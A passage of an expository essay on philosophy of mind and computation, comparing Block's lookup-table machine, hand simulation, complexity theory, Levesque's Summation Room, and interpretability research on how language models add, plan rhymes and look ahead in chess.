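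Block answered a similar objection by saying that intelligence doesn't require knowledge of current events. The programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. If the judge told this Crusoe the news, the table would have a reply, because it covers everything the judge could type. Block pointed out that the table would also have a reply to a description of an invention the programmers hadn't thought of, such as the laser. That description is one of the possible strings of letters, and the programmers must answer every string.

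So a changing world is a very serious problem for any table that someone could build, because the builders would have to guess which changes will happen and leave out the rest. It is not a separate problem for an imaginary table that covers every possible input. Savova and Peshkin's argument about resources is stronger. A system with limited memory can't prepare for every case separately, so it needs some way to apply what it has learned to cases it hasn't met.

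### What an impossible machine can refute

Whether the table's impossibility matters depends on the claim it is meant to refute. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, one logically possible exception refutes the definition. Shieber acknowledges that his calculation doesn't affect this argument. McDermott could save the definition by showing that the table thinks, but his compiler has to do the thinking beforehand. Block is therefore right about definitions. A machine that works out its replies may be intelligent even though one that looks up the same replies is not.

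Turing may not have been offering a definition. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. A lookup table that couldn't exist in this world is no exception to that claim. McDermott doesn't see what difference this makes, but it matters a great deal, because a counterexample that is only conceivable can refute a definition without weakening evidence. Footprints on a beach are good evidence that someone walked there, even though waves could conceivably have made them. To weaken that evidence, a sceptic would have to show that waves sometimes do make footprints.

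The possibility of Block's machine is no reason to suspect that a particular computer that answers well is using a complete table, because no such table could cover half a minute of conversation at the speed of speech. A more realistic worry is that the computer has stored answers to common questions, including the ones on the test. Language models do memorise some of their training text. Shieber's argument doesn't exclude this, but testers can check for it by asking questions that nobody could have prepared for.

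Block's machine is also a problem for the idea that understanding is just competence. The table answers questions, draws the right inferences and handles new cases, so by that standard it understands English for an hour. People who find this absurd can add the requirement that a system work out its answers instead of looking them up. This small change doesn't make consciousness a requirement or rule out computers.

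No such change is needed for capability. A complete table would be as capable as Aunt Bertha for as long as it lasted, and a robot it controlled could do as much damage as a person could.

A machine can produce a good plan without planning. If someone asked a giant lookup table for the quickest way to visit five shops, it would return a perfect route without comparing any routes, because its programmers would have made the comparison when they wrote the answer. To find out whether a machine planned, we therefore need to know how it produced its answer.

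### A clerk with a table and a clerk with weights

We can imagine a clerk operating Block's machine by hand. The clerk would look up the judge's remark in the table and copy out the matching reply. None of these steps would be impressive, and the clerk wouldn't need to understand the conversation. The same is true of a clerk who does a language model's multiplications and additions by hand. If unimpressive steps were enough to show that a system isn't intelligent, they would rule out intelligence in both the table and the network.

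Block rejects the table because all its steps do together is find a stored reply, not because each step is simple. In the same paper he also expresses doubts about a robot whose computer works out what a person would say from a description of that person's psychology. To strengthen the doubt, he replaces the computer with a tiny Chinese speaker who follows a manual, which is very close to a hand simulation. But he calls this part of his case incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that it went too far. Block also thought that some systems in which people manipulate symbols by rule would be intelligent, depending on how their internal states affected one another.

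A clerk who runs a network by hand has to calculate the reply to most questions, because the weights don't store it. A clerk with a lookup table only has to find the reply, which was in the table before the judge asked the question.

For the notebook model, a table of 144 stored answers takes up about as much paper as the 160 weights. But the table grows much faster than the model if the model uses more of the previous labels. Each additional label adds 48 weights and multiplies the number of table entries by 12. A version that used the last ten labels would have 544 weights, and the table that replaced it would have about 62 billion entries.

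## What the size and running time of a program show

A lookup table can grow much faster than the program it replaces. Researchers in computational complexity theory study such differences by working out how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some of these differences are large enough to count as differences in kind. Reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book are both finite tasks, but nobody could finish the second.

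### Polynomial and exponential growth

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2^n, so adding one to n doubles the number of steps. Suppose a clerk who takes ten seconds a step uses a method that needs n² steps, while a chip that does 10^15 steps a second uses a method that needs 2^n.

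| Problem size n | Clerk, n² steps | Chip, 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 minutes | A billionth of a second |
| 50 | 7 hours | 1 second |
| 66 | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 | 28 hours | 40 million years |

The clerk finishes first on problems of size 66 or larger, although the chip does each step 10^16 times faster. For large enough problems, a method whose number of steps grows more slowly beats any fixed advantage in speed.

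Multiplication and its reverse, factoring, are the standard example. Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu announced in September that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number set as a challenge to codebreakers. Hall asked in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* whether the researcher had used just "good old pencil and paper". A clerk could check the answer that way. If each factor has 130 digits, the school method takes 16,900 one-digit multiplications, or about two days at ten seconds each, plus the additions. But finding the factors by trying every possible divisor could take around 10^130 divisions, which no computer could do. Codebreakers use much faster methods, but the best one Aaronson knew of in 2011 still took far more than polynomial time.

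Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Aaronson likes this definition because the same methods count as efficient when people change the machine or the way they write down the input. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, while the difference between finite and infinite ignores most of what people care about, such as whether a solution is easier to check than to find. Replacing a chip with a clerk multiplies every running time by the same number, so it doesn't change whether a method counts as efficient.

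The line between polynomial and exponential time can still mislead. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10,000, even though only the second is polynomial. A more recent example involves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true takes exponential time in the hardest cases. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis is wrong. Aaronson (2026) reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that an OpenAI model refuted it in October with a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential growth but faster than any polynomial.

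Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. It could start to help only on longer formulas, which no computer could store. The discovery therefore changes what mathematicians know about how running time grows without making any real problem easier. To judge what a program can do in practice, we need to know how many steps it takes on problems of realistic size, as well as how fast that number grows.

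### Knowing an answer and knowing how to find it

Aaronson thinks that ordinary ideas about knowledge already depend on running time. One of his examples is the largest known prime. GIMPS (2024), a volunteer project that searches for large primes, announced a record of 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Nobody would accept "the first prime larger than 2^136,279,841 − 1" as a larger known prime, even though the phrase picks out exactly one prime and a simple program would eventually find it by testing one candidate after another.

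Aaronson's explanation is that mathematicians have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime. The number of steps it takes grows in proportion to the number of digits. In 2011 he knew of no comparably fast method that was certain to find the next prime. So having a description that fixes the answer and a program that would eventually produce it is not enough to know the answer.

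In a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The same fact answers both questions, so if knowledge were only a list of facts, these people would both know and not know it. Aaronson suggests that in such cases we are asking whether someone knows how to answer a whole family of questions. To ask "Do you know Spanish?" is to ask whether a person has some internal method for understanding and producing Spanish sentences, and Aaronson would add that the method must work in a reasonable amount of time.

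A "reasonable" running time can mean that the work grows moderately with the length of the input, or that the program finishes in a practical amount of time. A clerk working by hand from a language model's weights has a complete method for continuing any text. Attention adds work for each token in proportion to the text so far, so doubling the text at most quadruples the total work. That growth is as reasonable on paper as on a chip, but the clerk would need 31,000 years to produce one token of Mistral Large 4.

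Complexity theory can't settle Dennett's dispute with Searle about speed, because its usual classification ignores constant factors and the clerk's delay is a constant factor. But it does help us avoid the mistake of treating everything that is possible in principle as equally far from possible in practice.

### Whether a machine could pass and what passing would show

Aaronson separates the practical question of whether anyone could write a program that passes a demanding Turing test from the metaphysical question of whether passing would show that the program had a mind. He complains that opponents of AI often declare a thinking machine impossible in principle, and then support this by listing things no program can do. He suspects that many of them have never considered what they would say about a program that did all of those things.

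The argument from hand simulation can't help with the practical question, because a clerk could run good programs and bad ones alike.

Penrose argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a machine with fixed rules from seeing that its own rules are consistent, whereas mathematicians can see this. Aaronson replies that no such limit could stop a machine from passing a test of finite length. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A finite table like Block's could then cover every possible conversation. The table would not fit in the universe, but any function with a finite table is computable. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass must therefore argue that passing would take too much time, too much memory or too long a program.

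Aaronson formulates this as a speculation that any program able to pass the test would need resources that grow exponentially with the test's length. In 2011 he saw no compelling evidence for it and no prospect of proving or disproving it. Language models are now strong evidence against it, because they hold long conversations on almost any subject, and doubling the length of a conversation at most quadruples the computation. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential effort to find. Training has found very capable programs without exponential effort, although this doesn't show whether they would fool an expert judge for as long as the judge liked.

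Aaronson describes a common reply to Searle on the metaphysical question. A giant lookup table wouldn't understand its answers, but it couldn't exist either. If a compact and efficient program gave the same answers, we would have to explain how it did so with so little memory and time, and the obvious explanation would be that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but notes that it implies a program would be sentient because the resources it needs grow slowly, while a table with the same behaviour would not be sentient. He is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

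That reluctance seems right if sentience means having experiences. Limited memory is a reason to expect a program to contain general rules, because one rule can replace many stored answers, but it is not a similar reason to expect feelings. The reply to Searle is much stronger if understanding means competence, since applying general rules to new cases is a large part of competence.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* goes further than Aaronson and treats efficiency as necessary for consciousness, at least for some kinds of problem. Efficiency is not sufficient, because a computer can multiply ten-digit numbers quickly without being conscious. The paper argues partly that people would hesitate to call a creature sentient if it took a very long time to respond. But this confuses a slow machine with an inefficient method. If the test for consciousness were how efficiently running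 time grows with the size of the problem, the clerk's very slow paper process would pass whenever the chip did.

The same paper reports an objection to Searle from the computer scientist Ian Parberry, who argued that there is no possible world where computation takes no resources. This is a good objection to a room that relies on a table, because the table's size grows so quickly. It is much weaker against a room whose operator follows a compact program. There, Searle needs only an operator who works much faster than any person can, and we can imagine one without contradiction even if computation always takes resources.

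### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque designed a simpler version of the Chinese Room with a rulebook that can be examined. Searle had answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorised the rules and still didn't understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque argues that whether Searle would understand depends on what is in the book. A large Chinese course written in English could also tell its reader how to answer every message, and anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese. Searle's argument needs a book that lets him produce good answers without teaching him the language, and Levesque thinks there is no such book.

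Since nobody knew what a complete rulebook for Chinese would look like, Levesque chose addition instead. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers from people outside and has to hand back the total.

Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each divided into ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and continues until the twentieth number leads to a single entry, which gives the total. The example so far supports Searle, because the person has looked up the answer without adding anything, and memorising the book would not change this.

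But Book A needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^120 entries. If the book contained only 10^20 of the answers, roughly the most that Levesque thought anyone could store, the chance that it included the answer for a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180.

Book B does the same job in a few pages. It contains four short procedures and a 10 × 10 table with a two-digit entry for every pair of digits.

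- PROC1 finds the entry for two digits, such as 15 for 7 and 8.
- PROC2 combines one digit with a three-digit number, using PROC1 three times.
- PROC3 applies PROC2 to each digit in a column, keeping a three-digit running total.
- PROC4 applies PROC3 to the columns from right to left, writes down the last digit of each result and carries the other two digits into the next column.

In a smaller problem, 58 + 67 + 94, the person starts with the right-hand column and a running total of 000. PROC2 looks up the sum of the new digit and the last digit of the total, then the sum of the carried digit and the middle digit, and then the sum of any further carry and the first digit.

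| New digit | Old total | Three lookups | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 000 | 8 and 0: 08; 0 and 0: 00; 0 and 0: 00 | 008 |
| 7 | 008 | 7 and 8: 15; 1 and 0: 01; 0 and 0: 00 | 015 |
| 4 | 015 | 4 and 5: 09; 0 and 1: 01; 0 and 0: 00 | 019 |

The person writes down the 9, puts a zero in front of the two remaining digits, and begins the left-hand column with the result, 001. The digits 5, 6 and 9 turn this into 006, 012 and then 021. Writing 021 in front of the 9 gives 0219, which is the correct sum of 58, 67 and 94.

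This took 18 lookups. Twenty ten-digit numbers contain 200 digits, so the full task takes 600 lookups, or 100 minutes at ten seconds each. If the list had one more number, Book B would need 30 more lookups, while Book A would need ten billion times as many entries.

Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add. They might not realise it, especially if the book replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols. Levesque compares them to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, even though he wouldn't describe his ability that way. Similarly, Searle's report that he doesn't understand Chinese might not settle whether he has learned it.

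This works better for some parts of an ability than for others. A person who learned Book B in unfamiliar symbols could total any list written in those symbols, but couldn't use the skill to check a restaurant bill. Someone who had memorised rules for Chinese might write a sensible reply to a note saying that the building was on fire, and then stay where they were. Both would have a real skill, but it would be cut off from the rest of what they know and do. Ordinary speakers of a language don't have this gap, so it is reasonable to hesitate before saying that the person simply knows Chinese. But this hesitation is about the person, and defenders of the systems reply credit the understanding to the whole system.

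### Other ways of getting the sums

Levesque realised that ruling out Book A doesn't prove his point, because some other book might produce the totals by a trick that is neither a complete table nor addition. He therefore tried to show that any book that could exist and produce the totals would teach its reader to add.

Levesque first considers books with larger tables. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a 100 × 100 table. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes about 10^20 entries. The person uses it to add the twenty numbers one by one. Levesque counts both methods as addition. Ordinary column addition also relies on memorised sums, and a person with a better memory could treat larger blocks of digits as single units. Someone adding in binary would need only a 2 × 2 table.

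But Levesque denies that a person who looked up the sum of just two ten-digit numbers in the device would be adding. The table is the same size as in Book C, so size alone can't explain the difference. Levesque attributes it to generality. With a small change, Book B would work for lists of any length and numbers with any number of digits, while the single lookup doesn't show how to handle other cases. He admits that we are extending "a courtesy" when we say the reader of Book B can add, because strictly speaking they have learned only to add lists of one size.

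He then argues that if the answers won't fit in a table, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. As long as this uses no outside help, such as a calculator or another person, he would call it addition, however strange the method looked. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a way of multiplying large numbers that takes far fewer steps than the school method and looks quite different from it, but everyone accepts it as multiplication.

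Instead of taking the digits apart, the person could also count out a pebble for each unit in all twenty numbers, push the pebbles into one heap and count the heap. The instructions for this are even shorter than Book B, but the heap could contain nearly 200 billion pebbles, which would take more than 6,000 years to count at one a second. One more digit in each number would make the heap about ten times larger. Levesque overlooks methods like this, which save memory by using exponential time. Combining heaps and counting them is surely a way of adding, so these methods don't rescue Searle's argument, but they show that ruling out the table leaves more possibilities than Levesque says.

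Addition is also an unusually favourable example. Every list of numbers has one correct total, and mathematicians can prove that a general procedure always gives it, which leaves little doubt that the procedure adds. Chinese conversation has no such definition of a correct reply, and a program might answer most questions well while relying on rough guesses that fail in unusual cases.

Levesque accepts that he can't inspect a rulebook for Chinese, but argues that the burden of proof now falls on those who think one could fake understanding. If nobody can fake a 12-digit answer to a 200-digit message, he sees no reason to suppose that anyone can fake a long, unrestricted conversation. This is a fair challenge to someone who thinks the room's answers come from a simple trick. Searle could reply that he never said they did. He allowed the program to be as sophisticated as its designers liked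 and still denied that running it produced conscious understanding, and the Summation Room provides no evidence that it does.

### Four programs compared

Levesque's books and the heap of pebbles differ in both memory and time, so it helps to compare hand simulation with other imaginary machines on both. The rules of chess allow only finitely many games, so a tiny program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. Aaronson suggests it would need very roughly 10^60 steps, which is far too many to run. This is why a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

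The table assumes that a language model with a trillion weights takes up about 10^13 bits. Its times are based on Mistral Large 4 and a chip that does 10^15 operations a second.

| Process | Size of the program or table | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network on a chip | 10^13 bits | 10^11 operations per token, or a ten-thousandth of a second |
| The same network by hand | 10^13 bits | 10^11 operations per token, or 31,000 years |
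| Lookup table for every 100-token prompt | 10^470 entries | About 100 steps, if the right entry were within reach |
| Perfect chess by exhaustive search | A few pages | 10^60 steps, or 3 × 10^37 years on a chip |

The clerk differs from the chip only in speed. A relay of clerks could physically produce a token in 31,000 years. But the universe doesn't contain enough matter to build the table, and the chess program would run for more than 10^27 times the universe's present age.

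Faster machines would hardly help with exhaustive search. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves on each turn, looking one half-move further ahead takes 30 times as long. Replacing a clerk with a chip makes each step 10^16 times faster, but that allows only about 11 more half-moves. The same speedup cuts the language model's running time from 31,000 years to a ten-thousandth of a second.

Aaronson acknowledges that perfect play on an ordinary board doesn't count as exponential, because 10^60 is a fixed number. To study how running time grows, computer scientists consider chess on larger and larger boards, and they have proved that no method can play perfectly on an n × n board in polynomial time. Even the ordinary game is too large for the exhaustive method to be useful.

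A clerk who simulates a language model by hand runs the program already in use, whereas Block's machine replaces it with a completely different one. Whatever we learn about the clerk's steps is therefore true of the real network, including whether they include general rules or comparisons of possible actions. This difference also weakens a common reason for dismissing hand simulation, which is that the clerk is as unreal as Block's machine and so neither has anything to do with actual computers.

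A small program isn't necessarily an intelligent one. A program that played perfect chess by searching every possible line of play would be tiny. It would plan in the sense used here, because it would compare courses of action, but it would have no way to pick out the moves worth considering. A program that plays well with limited memory and time has to leave out most of the possibilities. If it chooses well across many unfamiliar positions, something in the program must be selecting promising moves or judging positions without following them to the end.

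### Counting prompts

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. A table that stored even one bit for each prompt would need about 10^470 bits, while a model with a trillion weights has about 10^13. The model therefore can't contain a separate entry for each prompt, and must produce most of its replies by applying the same weights to many different texts.

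The number of prompts a program can answer does not, by itself, show whether its replies are any good. A one-line program that answers "What?" to everything also covers 10^470 prompts. Gyges points out in *Building the Chinese Room* that "What?" would often be the right answer. A room that accepts any 100-character message written with the 20,000 most common Chinese characters would need a table with about 10^430 entries, but nearly all of those messages would be gibberish, which a single rule could handle.

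Gyges then imagines shrinking the rest of the table. The writer of the rulebook might replace many entries with a rule for questions about a person mentioned earlier. That rule has to include a way to tell words for people from other words and to keep track of who is being discussed. Gyges concludes that the only way to make the book smaller is to put understanding into it.

A program's small size doesn't by itself show that it captures what Chinese text means. File-compression software can shorten Chinese text by finding repeated strings of characters, but it can't answer questions about the text. It matters how the program saves space. A rule that gives suitable replies to millions of new questions about people must capture something about how Chinese refers to people, whereas a shorter code for a common phrase need not.

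The more serious objection is that real conversation uses only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and some of those come up far more often than others. Even in ordinary English, there are far too many possible prompts to list in a table. A hundred tokens make up about 75 words, and at Shieber's five bits a word, that allows for about 10^113 different texts. But people also ask many of the same questions repeatedly.

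A model could store replies to many common questions. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a reply of 100 tokens takes about 1,600 bits. Weights totaling 10^13 bits could hold about six billion such replies if they were used for nothing else. That would be enough to impress anyone who asked only common questions, and the model could combine stored fragments to answer many more.

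The count therefore rules out a complete table but not partial memorisation. The Summation Room supplies one kind of question that can test for memorisation, the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. If the numbers are drawn at random, the list has almost certainly never appeared before, so a model that gives the right total without outside help must have worked it out. Success at many such sums would still be evidence only about addition, since the same model might repeat a memorised paragraph when asked about the causes of the First World War.

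### Reading chess into a waterfall

Size and running time also help to answer the argument that people can interpret almost any object as performing any computation. Searle made this claim about a wall, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a similar argument, and Aaronson's version uses a waterfall. If the argument is right, what the clerk writes down makes no difference, because it would count as running a chess program or a language model only to somebody who chose to interpret it that way.

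The argument first treats the waterfall as something that turns starting states into final states. Suppose three arrangements of the water, A, B and C, lead to three others, D, E and F. An observer can label A "2 + 2" and D "4", label B "3 + 5" and E "8", and label C "6 + 1" and F "7". Under these labels, the waterfall gets three sums right. With enough states and labels, an observer could make it play chess or factor large numbers. Since the water does the same thing under every set of labels, Searle and others conclude that a computation has no meaning of its own.

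But the observer had to work out that 3 + 5 = 8 before writing "8" beside E. Aaronson's reply extends this point to chess. To get real help from a waterfall, a person would need one method for turning any position into a starting state of the water and another for turning the final state into a good move. Aaronson thinks these translations would almost certainly require solving the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, and that takes about the same time and memory.

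This is a conjecture, and proving it would require a precise account of the physics of waterfalls. But it gives a test that doesn't depend on which labels we choose. If we can play chess just as well without the waterfall, then the waterfall wasn't computing the moves.

A defender of the waterfall might answer that ordinary computers need translations too, since somebody has to decide which voltages stand for a knight. Aaronson agrees but says the translation must be simple compared with the task. If people wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, factoring would take no work, but only because whoever wrote down the number had already factored it.

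Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They wanted to count a problem among the hardest if a solution to it would help to solve all the others. But if the translation from one problem to another may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem directly, so every problem would qualify. They therefore allowed only much weaker translations, such as ones that use very little working memory. Aaronson proposes a similar rule for philosophers, under which a claim that a waterfall and a chess program carry out equivalent computations means something only if a method too weak to play chess can translate between them.

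Aaronson's reply undermines the claim that whether something is running a program is entirely a matter of interpretation. It doesn't prove that a chess program's symbols mean anything to the program, and Searle could accept the rule and still deny that they do.

Hand simulation passes Aaronson's test easily. A clerk simulating a large language model needs only one translation table, which converts pieces of text into token numbers and back. Nobody could answer a question about chess or history using only that table. The answer depends on the billions of multiplications and additions between the two conversions.

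## What trained networks compute: stored answers, procedures and plans

The arithmetic between the two conversions could retrieve a stored answer, work out a new one, or do some of each. There are too many possible prompts for a language model to have a reply stored for every one, but that doesn't tell us how it answers any particular prompt. Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to find that out.

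### How much the weights can store

A model that gives the right value of 2^100 may have copied it from its training text or calculated it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such strings only by memorising them.

Each string had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits of information and the whole string carries 704. The researchers used the trained model's predictions to work out how far each string could be compressed. If a string can be compressed to 200 bits, the model has memorised 504 bits of it. Adding up these savings over all the strings gives the total that the model has memorised.

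As the researchers used larger sets of strings, this total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Training may not store the strings as compactly as possible, so the true limit could be higher.

Measured capacity also depends on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with made-up facts that found about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 for small models trained on random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold about two billion replies of 100 tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because that model would be 50,000 times larger than the largest one in the random-string experiment.

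Ordinary text has patterns that a model can learn instead of memorising every passage. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. In their own experiments with text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. Models trained on more text than that held less information about each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between passages to save space, and so learns general patterns.

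The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on very few passages could complete all of them. For models trained on many passages, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages outside the training set. So a model that completes a training passage correctly hasn't necessarily memorised it. However, the researchers had removed duplicates from the training text, and a famous speech that appears thousands of times in ordinary training data is much more likely to be stored in the weights.

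### A small addition table and a rough estimate

A procedure can use stored answers, as the one in Levesque's Book B uses a 10 × 10 table to add long numbers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture of procedure and stored answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", each a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the features that raised or lowered one another on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they altered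 the same features in the original to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a stored association and a two-step procedure at the same time.

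The addition study, first presented in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, covered sums such as 36 + 59. To learn what each feature responded to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that Claude handled the size of the total and its final digit separately.

- Features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for totals near 92.
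- Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led, through a stored table of final digits, to a feature for totals ending in 5.

The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of final digits needs only 100. Book B carries digits from one column to the next, but Claude made a rough estimate instead.

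When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how textbooks explain addition, but the graph shows that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

Claude also used the stored table outside arithmetic questions. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This suggests that Claude calculated the year, because a memorised citation would not depend on a general rule about final digits.

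Earlier researchers had found procedures in much smaller networks. Many of them studied modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, so that 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock. Lindsey and colleagues report that Ziming Liu and colleagues found networks that represented the numbers as points on a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues then proposed that such networks add two numbers by adding their angles. The network can do this by multiplying and adding coordinates, because

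cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

This method became known as the Clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different one, which they called Pizza. Two networks can therefore give the same answers by different procedures, and researchers can tell them apart only by examining their internal values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for something similar in three medium-sized language models. They found that the models represented numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. A helix goes round like a clock hand while also moving steadily forward, so a position on it can represent both a number's place in a repeating cycle and its size. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many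 partial rules that each respond to certain patterns in the numbers. Researchers have not settled which description fits best, and different models may well use different methods, but neither description has the model storing a complete table of sums.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Claude chooses a rhyme in advance. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude had produced the first word of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one token at a time might.

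When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "like a" comparison disappeared because it had been leading up to the rabbit. When they suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green", the line became likely to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any token other than the line break had no effect.

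To test whether this held for other poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

These results are strong for the cases they cover, because when the researchers changed a word Claude had planned but not yet written, the words before it changed too. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those examples, the graphs show only a small part of what the model does. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

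### Future moves in chess

Some of the earliest good evidence of planning inside a network came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network of the program Leela Chess Zero on its own, without the move-by-move search that most chess programs use. The network scores the available moves in a position in a single forward pass. The researchers chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

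The researchers first trained a probe, a simple calculation meant to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. It identified the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they ran the network again with some internal values replaced. Replacing the values for the later move's destination square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found parts of the network that appeared to carry information about the later move back to the earlier one.

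Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly with the position. The paper also found evidence that the network considers several possible lines of play. This is the closest match to planning in the sense of comparing possible courses of action, and nobody programmed the network to search.

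A network can also look ahead but not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the right move emerges partway through the calculation but the network's final output favors another. It concludes that the network's learned preferences override its look-ahead. Evidence of a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

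### How common planning is in language models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so other researchers have looked for planning in models whose weights they can download. They disagree about how common planning is, partly because they test for different things.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal values over many first lines ending in one rhyme, and did the same for another rhyme. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's values at the end of a new first line. Gemma2 9B would normally have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers shifted its values towards the rhyme in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

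Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line to rhyme with, every model still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They conclude that even models with a billion weights plan in this way.

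Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models use the information about the coming rhyme that is present at the line break. Their probes could detect the rhyme there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But when they replaced the values at the line break with values from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. This worked in up to 63% of attempts, with a margin of error of about 15 points because the test used only five pairs of couplets. Most of the effect came from five attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens.

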